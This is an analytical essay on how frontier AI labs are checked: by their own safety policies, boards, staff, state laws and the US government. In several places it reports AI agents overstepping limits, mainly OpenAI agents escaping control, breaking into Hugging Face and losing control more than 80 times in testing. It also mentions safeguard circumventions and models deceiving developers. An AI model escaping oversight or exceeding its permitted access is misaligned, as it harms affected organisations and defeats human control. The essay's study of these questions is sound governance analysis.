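One argument is especially open to motivated reasoning in a frontier lab because it presents an ambition as a duty. It goes roughly as follows.

Premise A: Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever this lab does.

Premise B: This lab would be more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place.

Premise C: The lab's care does more good than its participation does harm by speeding up the race.

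Conclusion: This lab should build powerful AI and stay at the front.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes a similar argument. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moves, and the careful ones could no longer do useful research on safety.

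The obvious objection is that every lab can use the argument. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to develop advanced AI alone, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. Each lab that acts on the argument also makes premise A more convincing to the others.

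This doesn't refute the argument. One of the five labs may be right, and premise B only requires a lab to be better than its likely replacement, which could be true of several labs at once. But a lab's confidence in premise B is almost no evidence for it, since the labs that are wrong are just as confident. Someone who doesn't work for any of the labs would have to make the comparison.

Premise C is weaker still, because it can fail even when premise B is true. In a made-up example, a rival working alone would run a 20% risk of disaster. A more careful lab joins the race and wins half the time. The competition makes both hurry, so the rival's risk rises to 26% and the newcomer's is 16%. The average risk is now 21%, so the world is slightly worse off because the newcomer joined, even though it is the more careful of the two.

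A lab that took the argument seriously could announce in advance when it would step aside. OpenAI did something like this in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it instead. But OpenAI would judge which projects qualified, so motivated reasoning could affect that decision too.

### The coin-jar experiment

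When Olah said that every frontier lab works under bad incentives, he was disclosing a conflict of interest. Disclosure is often the first remedy that professions and lawmakers try. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether it protects people who receive advice from advisers with conflicts of interest.

The researchers randomly assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be advisers or estimators. The task was to guess the value of the coins in six jars, each holding between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made their own guess. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value.

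One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Advisers in the other two groups had a conflict of interest, because they earned more (up to $5.50) the further the guess was above the true value. In one of these groups, a bold note under the suggestion told estimators that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed, while in the other, estimators did not know this. The table shows Cain's averages. The true average value was $18.16.

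| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's payoff per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's payoff per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

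Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4. Estimators who saw the warning moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Their errors grew significantly. They also earned less, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

The researchers had predicted that advisers would exaggerate more. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. The adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Advisers also gave private estimates, with a bonus for accuracy, and those with a reason to inflate their advice gave private estimates more than a dollar higher than the other advisers did. They may have partly persuaded themselves, but this difference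 could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Students generally underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but only because high and low misses cancelled out. Cain attributes the larger errors to more biased advice combined with more widely scattered guesses. To allow for the students' low estimates, Cain also measured errors against what advisers with no reason to inflate thought the jars were worth. By that measure, disclosure raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms in further experiments and again describes how disclosure can lead to more biased advice.

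A lab's admission that it has conflicts of interest doesn't make its other claims more reliable, although it may make people trust them more. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad financial news gained credibility, at least for a while. A listener impressed by Olah's candour might be a little more inclined to believe Anthropic's next risk assessment, even though what he said is a reason to be slightly more sceptical of it. Staff may also feel that they have done their duty by warning everyone. Listeners who do want to discount the lab's claims can't know by how much.

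The analogy is weak in several ways. The advisers were anonymous students with a few dollars at stake, while a lab has a reputation that lasts for years. The estimators had nobody else to ask, but the public can also listen to rival labs, journalists and evaluators. Most importantly, Olah used his admission to ask for other judges, which the note on the advice form did not do. A disclosure that leads people to find better information could help them even if the warning alone would not.

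Other differences make the labs' position worse. In the last three rounds of the experiment, everyone learned the true value of each jar, but it may take years to find out whether a lab has underestimated the risk of a catastrophe. Experiments on disclosure have also had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments with results more favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. If the people in a frontier lab are sincere, as Olah says, their audience will not have that clue.

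Evidence from medicine is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a Massachusetts disclosure law that reduced prescriptions for several classes of drugs. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies, and led the companies to make larger payments to fewer doctors. Both laws dealt with specific financial ties, whereas Olah's admission contained no figures that anyone could check.

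### Public benefit status and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Founders who distrust their own future judgement can try to bind themselves by writing a public purpose into their lab's legal form or giving people without a financial stake some control over its board.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's business took the same form in its 2025 restructuring. The status makes it hard for shareholders to sue directors for holding back a profitable model, but it doesn't stop directors who want to release one. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over a failure to weigh the public purpose, so outsiders harmed by a model can't sue on that ground. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI dropped it in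 2024, and CNBC reported the change only the following year.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check on Anthropic because power over who runs the company matters more than power to give advice. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and held special shares that would let them elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

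The Trust has a smaller role in individual safety decisions. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. In April 2026 the company gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of these assessments and to approve the reviewers. The board and the Trust must also approve an assessment if it relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway.

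That last rule is well chosen, because it requires people without a financial stake to accept the argument that a lab under pressure would most like to believe. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about interpreting the policy, presumably including whether an assessment relies on the argument heavily enough to need approval. The board also only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The hardest test for the Trust would be holding back a profitable model against the wishes of both management and large investors.

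### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board faced a test of that kind in November 2023, although the dispute was not about holding back a model. A non-profit then controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving almost no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

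The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it did not control the staff and computing power that made the company valuable. Staff could quit, and Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, was ready to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter does not show how many signed it for that reason, out of loyalty, or because the board would not explain itself.

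The evidence that investors defeated a safety board here is thin. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that the decision to fire Altman came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute.

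The case is better evidence about how boards enforce their decisions. Directors who stop a release need enough staff and business partners to accept the decision, so they need to give reasons that people believe. A board that published clear evidence of danger might do much better than OpenAI's board did. But it would be asking employees to accept a loss, and they would have their own reasons to doubt the evidence.

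### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3

Safety frameworks are meant to settle such decisions before a particular model and its expected revenue are at stake. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to rules of the form "if a model can do this, we need these safeguards". Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, mainly addressed the risk that people would steal a model or use it to make chemical or biological weapons.

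Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3 the most significant update so far. The table compares version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Question | Version 2.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards are not ready? | Anthropic uses equally strong interim measures or, failing that, withdraws the model. It pauses training of equal or stronger models until security meets the standard | For the most capable models, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
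| What if a competitor is less careful? | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry alone |
| Who accepts the safety case? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and the Trust in some cases |
| Who approves changes to the policy? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |
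| Must outsiders review the risk assessment? | Anthropic seeks expert input | Yes, for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models, and whenever the Trust asks |

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that can dramatically automate AI research, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, where the race model predicts the strongest pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

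Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

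These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. The competitive reason is also clear. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer also reported the remark.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic broke its word by rewriting the policy, and that some now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic can reply that its policy always allowed amendments and that a footnote in version 2.1 allowed for lower safeguards if a rival acted recklessly. But the footnote was an exception for a particular emergency, and version 3 changed the general rule. Anthropic made this change even though it wrote in version 3 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones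 carry on, had not yet arisen.

Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, so the charge that it broke its rules seems wrong. For outsiders, though, the practical effect is much the same as if it had. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would be expensive, and it offers little protection if the company can withdraw it before then.

The older policy changed what Anthropic built. To comply with ASL-3, the company developed filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and put them into use in May 2025. This is evidence against the strongest version of premise 2. That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend on such thefts. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic alone decided whether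 to accept it.

Anthropic also found small lapses when it reviewed its first year under the policy. One set of tests finished three days late, and the company responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. It judged, probably rightly, that none of the lapses mattered much, but they show how a company that writes, interprets and amends its own rules can change them to match its practice.

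Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs", and doubts that it could do the same at higher levels. This experience supports a limited form of premise 2, that internal rules can hold when the burden of following them is reasonable but are much less dependable when a lab expects to fall behind by following them. Consistent with this, the company concludes in its own policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge every relevant developer's case for safety.

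### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's. OpenAI says it needs to respond to changes at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

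OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote. If labs applied them honestly, two labs could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other without limit, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But if every lab adopted the same clause, all their safeguards could fall to just above the level of the least careful lab. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its conditions, including the difficult one about overall risk, while a competitor was taking its customers.

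OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came under strain in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI found early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

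That is a large sacrifice for a company short of computing power, and a lab that cared only about speed would probably have avoided it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company gave Astra the Critical rating, which requires stronger safeguards, in September. Later that month, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.

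OpenAI's rules seem to have become stricter under strain, at least for a while. But this happened after a public incident had already damaged the company, which suggests that outside attention was part of the reason. The stability of the staff who apply the rules is also in doubt. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders cannot easily verify even whether the team still exists.

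### Resigning or staying

Employees can also act as an internal safeguard, since a lab cannot train a model without them. Anthropic promises its staff anonymous ways to report breaches of its policy, protection from retaliation, and contracts that do not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Since July 2026 it has had to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the material is highly sensitive. An employee who disagrees with a report can alert the board but can't block a release.

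The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

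Robinson's complaint deserves particular weight because his job let him see how OpenAI turned its test results into public statements. Two resignations can't show what thousands of other employees think, but they fit the wider worries Mills's sources described.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind current AI, used *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to urge safety-minded staff to follow others who had left. The case for leaving is that a skilled employee helps a lab move faster, and a respected one makes it look more trustworthy. Salaries and shares also give people who stay a reason to keep finding the lab's conduct acceptable. If enough people left, the lab would have to slow down or change.

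The usual reply is that careful people do more good inside a lab, because if they left, less careful people would replace them and they would lose access to the strongest models and to the meetings where the lab decides what to do with them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shows that someone can stay without playing down the danger. According to the same newsletter, he personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he considers current models low-risk.

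This reply applies the "better us than someone less careful" argument to one person instead of a company. Every employee can use it, including those who are wrong about their influence. It is somewhat more convincing for an individual, because a single safety researcher probably does little to speed up the race, and the lab might hire someone worse.

Some people who defend staying at a lab add that labs mind delay far more than expense. A lab might give its safety researchers 5% of its computing power with little complaint, which could be far more than they would have elsewhere and would let them do valuable research. But this arrangement lasts only as long as the researchers don't interfere with release dates, and premise 2 is largely about decisions on when to train and release.

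OpenAI's staff quickly changed a major decision in November 2023. Nearly all of them threatened to leave together, and they said what would make them stay. A person who resigns alone has much less bargaining power and loses it by leaving. Employees who worry about safety could do the same as OpenAI's staff by agreeing on their conditions before a crisis. Even one employee could write down what would make them leave and give the note to a friend outside the company, since each new reason to stay may seem convincing at the time.

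How much good someone can do inside a lab also depends on their job. A tester who can delay a launch has a good reason to stay, and so might a researcher whose findings change how the lab trains its models. The case for staying is much weaker for an engineer whose main task is to make training faster, however worried that engineer is.

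## Governments as overseers, customers and rivals

Premise 3 is that governments are a necessary but not sufficient check on the labs. They are necessary because a state has four powers that no employee, pope, newspaper or hired evaluator has. It can compel a lab to hand over documents, stop it from releasing a model, fine it, and prosecute the people who run it. A large enough fine also changes the lab's incentives, which criticism alone usually can't do.

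By December 2026, US authorities had ordered one lab to disclose information and forced another to withdraw its best models. California was asking a court to impose fines. Whether government oversight is enough depends on how governments use these powers, how much they let the public see, and what else they want from the labs.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the main federal arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". A lab may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, whom the lab and the government choose together.

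Formally, the government can demand nothing, because the order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway without a new statute or an existing one, which the order does not invoke.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 that month was less voluntary than the order suggests. At the government's request, the company gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners, and Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a request carries an implicit threat when the government has just shut down a competitor's models. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached much the same conclusion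 in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The public can see very little of this system. The administration finished the framework around 1 August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents.

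The government withheld all 30 records it had found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, 60 pages in total, claiming that they were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. One record is the seven-page framework itself. Another 28, nearly all emails, told labs which partners could have early access to a model. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security and the confidentiality of the labs' customer lists.

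Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of dangerous test tasks would help attackers and let labs train for the test. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review frontier models before release, but points out that under encryption export rules, the government published the key lengths that triggered a review and kept only its methods classified. She wants the same for AI, with written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default when the review period ends. She also says the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments.

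Secrecy also affects competition, because a small company can't prepare for a threshold it has never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big companies have read the rules, while the administration largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the letter reportedly followed a US company's warning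 that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stopped users from finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and common to other companies' models. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic announced four days later that the controls had been lifted, and restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

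One letter therefore did what no outside critic could have done, and faster than a court normally could. But its legal basis was doubtful. Export law covers the transfer of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software was not one. Mayer Brown also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive.

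The decision also involved little formal process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review. The government did not publish the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action arbitrary because it followed no formal test and no agreed threshold for danger.

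The lack of a threshold for stopping a release matters for safety as well as fairness. A lab that knows which test result will stop a release has a reason to build safeguards to prevent it, while a lab that can't predict the decision has more reason to stay on good terms with the officials who make it.

### State and European laws, and British testing

Other governments have published their rules. California and New York apply theirs to large developers of frontier models. The European Union applies its strictest duties to models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The United Kingdom has a testing body but no comparable law.

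| Government | What it can demand | What the public sees | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | A safety framework that the lab must follow, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Frameworks and release reports, with anonymised incident summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | A similar framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Published frameworks, with some redactions | Starts in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
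| European Union (AI Act) | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model and order its withdrawal | A summary of training data, while most safety documents go to the Commission | Duties since August 2025 and Commission enforcement since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
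| United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | Nothing, since labs give access voluntarily | Whatever test results the institute publishes | No power to fine a lab or stop a release |

A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. For a company with revenue at that rate for a full year, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion. Only the European fine is large enough to affect a decision about a profitable release, and the Commission had held the power to impose it for just four months.

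California's law lets the state fine a lab that breaks its own published safety framework. This partly addresses the complaint that labs can ignore their own rules, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy contained fewer firm promises about pausing, so California had less to enforce.

The law also has a gap, which the Hugging Face attack exposed. A loss of control generally counts as a serious incident only if it causes death or injury. Separate categories cover catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that greatly raise the risk of it. A lab could probably argue that none of these categories covers an agent that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants compulsory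 incident reporting, backed by a power to investigate.

Europe's powers are the broadest, but the Commission has also relied on cooperation. On 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. Its power to demand access did not start until August.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a state body can be useful without the power to compel labs. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. It said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. This gave the public a second opinion from outside the lab, which the secret American framework has not provided.

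The institute can test these models only because labs allow it, and a rule made in Washington could stop them from doing so. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent assessments of the framework.

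### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI shows how compulsory investigation can add to what a lab discloses publicly. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that Rob Bonta had ordered OpenAI to provide information about the Hugging Face incident and others. He sued on 16 November, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

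These incidents may vary widely in severity. An agent that reaches a forbidden website for a second is much less worrying than hundreds of agents attacking a company for two and a half days, but the two count the same. Still, the difference between 27 and 80 is what one would expect if a lab chose what to disclose, and that difference became public because a state was investigating.

The complaint makes two main accusations. The first is that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, although it had removed their safeguards and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, which made the attack foreseeable. This second accusation is close to premise 1, but it is still an unproven allegation from one side of the case.

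OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The problem's presence at other labs is relevant to whether the suit is fair to OpenAI, but it should not reassure the public.

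California's powers also have limits. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a determined company can resist even a legal demand for months. The fines are small too, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

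Bonta is using general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both cited on the complaint's title page, although an unfair-competition claim can also rest on breaches of other laws. Other states have also acted. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over ChatGPT's safety, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of state attorneys general who want answers about the July attack. All of this is civil action. To convict a lab's managers of hacking, a prosecutor would generally have to prove that they meant to break into the computers, which is difficult when their agents did it without being told to.

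### The Defense Department and Anthropic's two limits

A government that oversees the labs may also be one of their customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

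After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. LeoDex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls* reports that Trump also called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that month.

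The department mainly argued that Congress and an elected president set the limits on military force and surveillance, and that a private supplier has no mandate to add its own. It also said it couldn't rely on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. It said it did not want to use AI for either of the two purposes, and that existing law and policy already covered them.

Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A lawful use could therefore still be mass surveillance. Anthropic also pointed out that officials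 had made contradictory threats, both to label it a security risk and to force it to supply its models because they were essential to national security.

Since both sides said they opposed the two uses, their dispute was mostly over who would decide borderline cases. The department has a good point. Few people would want weapons manufacturers to choose which wars the army may fight, and Anthropic's managers are unelected too. But Anthropic only declined to sell a particular service. It didn't try to stop the government from using other suppliers, and the department could have bought the service from one of them.

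OpenAI signed a contract with the department for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. When labs are racing, one that refuses a customer's terms can quickly lose the business to a competitor, even when the customer is a government.

The supply-chain label is much harder to defend than the decision to cancel the contract, because it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The administration was still defending its position in court in August.

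This history made the June export controls look suspicious. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the controls were a safety decision or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. But the government also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, and it lifted Anthropic's controls in less than three weeks. Mayer Brown says the public record gave the government some factual basis for its fears, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government could have settled most of the doubt by publishing its reasons.

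The June framework continues the conflict of interest because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. The official who decides which models the government should examine works for the department that buys AI and punished a lab for limiting its use. The labs also have a reason to please this customer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures.

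Some critics conclude that the government should have less power over releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any administration could use a checkpoint before release as a political tool, however good its designers' intentions. AEI, another think tank, fears that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. The Center for American Progress also worries about abuse, such as an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election, but it wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review. Its proposal deals better with a dangerous model, because an administration with no lawful way to stop one would probably stretch another law, as the administration did in June.

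### The argument from competition with China

States also compete with each other over AI. The usual argument is that American labs must not slow down because Chinese labs would catch up, and that a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the risks of moving fast. Olah listed this competition among the pressures on labs. It affects labs directly, because their staff may believe the argument, and indirectly, when governments weaken their checks on labs.

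For example, Trump pulled an earlier version of the June order amid concerns that it could hurt US competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, shows that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final order allows 30. Nobody outside knows how long a proper test takes, but the government gave up two-thirds of its maximum time before testing any models under the order.

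In the race model, a government that tells its labs that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe raises enmity, which is how bad each side thinks it would be if the other won. This gives the labs a reason to accept more risk. Export controls on advanced chips affect the size of the lead instead. If they keep the rival further behind, the leader has room to be more cautious, but it has to choose to do so.

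Competition with China can also make a government stricter. Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington feared military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries might misuse advanced models. The same rivalry therefore both shortened the review period and helped to take two models offline. It seems to make a government strict about dangers that an enemy could exploit, such as stolen hacking tools. It gives the government less reason to worry about a lab losing control of its own system, and the classified test in the June order covers only cyber capabilities.

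The argument from competition is partly right. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Many leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. The framework excludes open models, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese ones. A business that lost access to Fable in June could have switched to a Chinese model that the Commerce Department had no power to withdraw.

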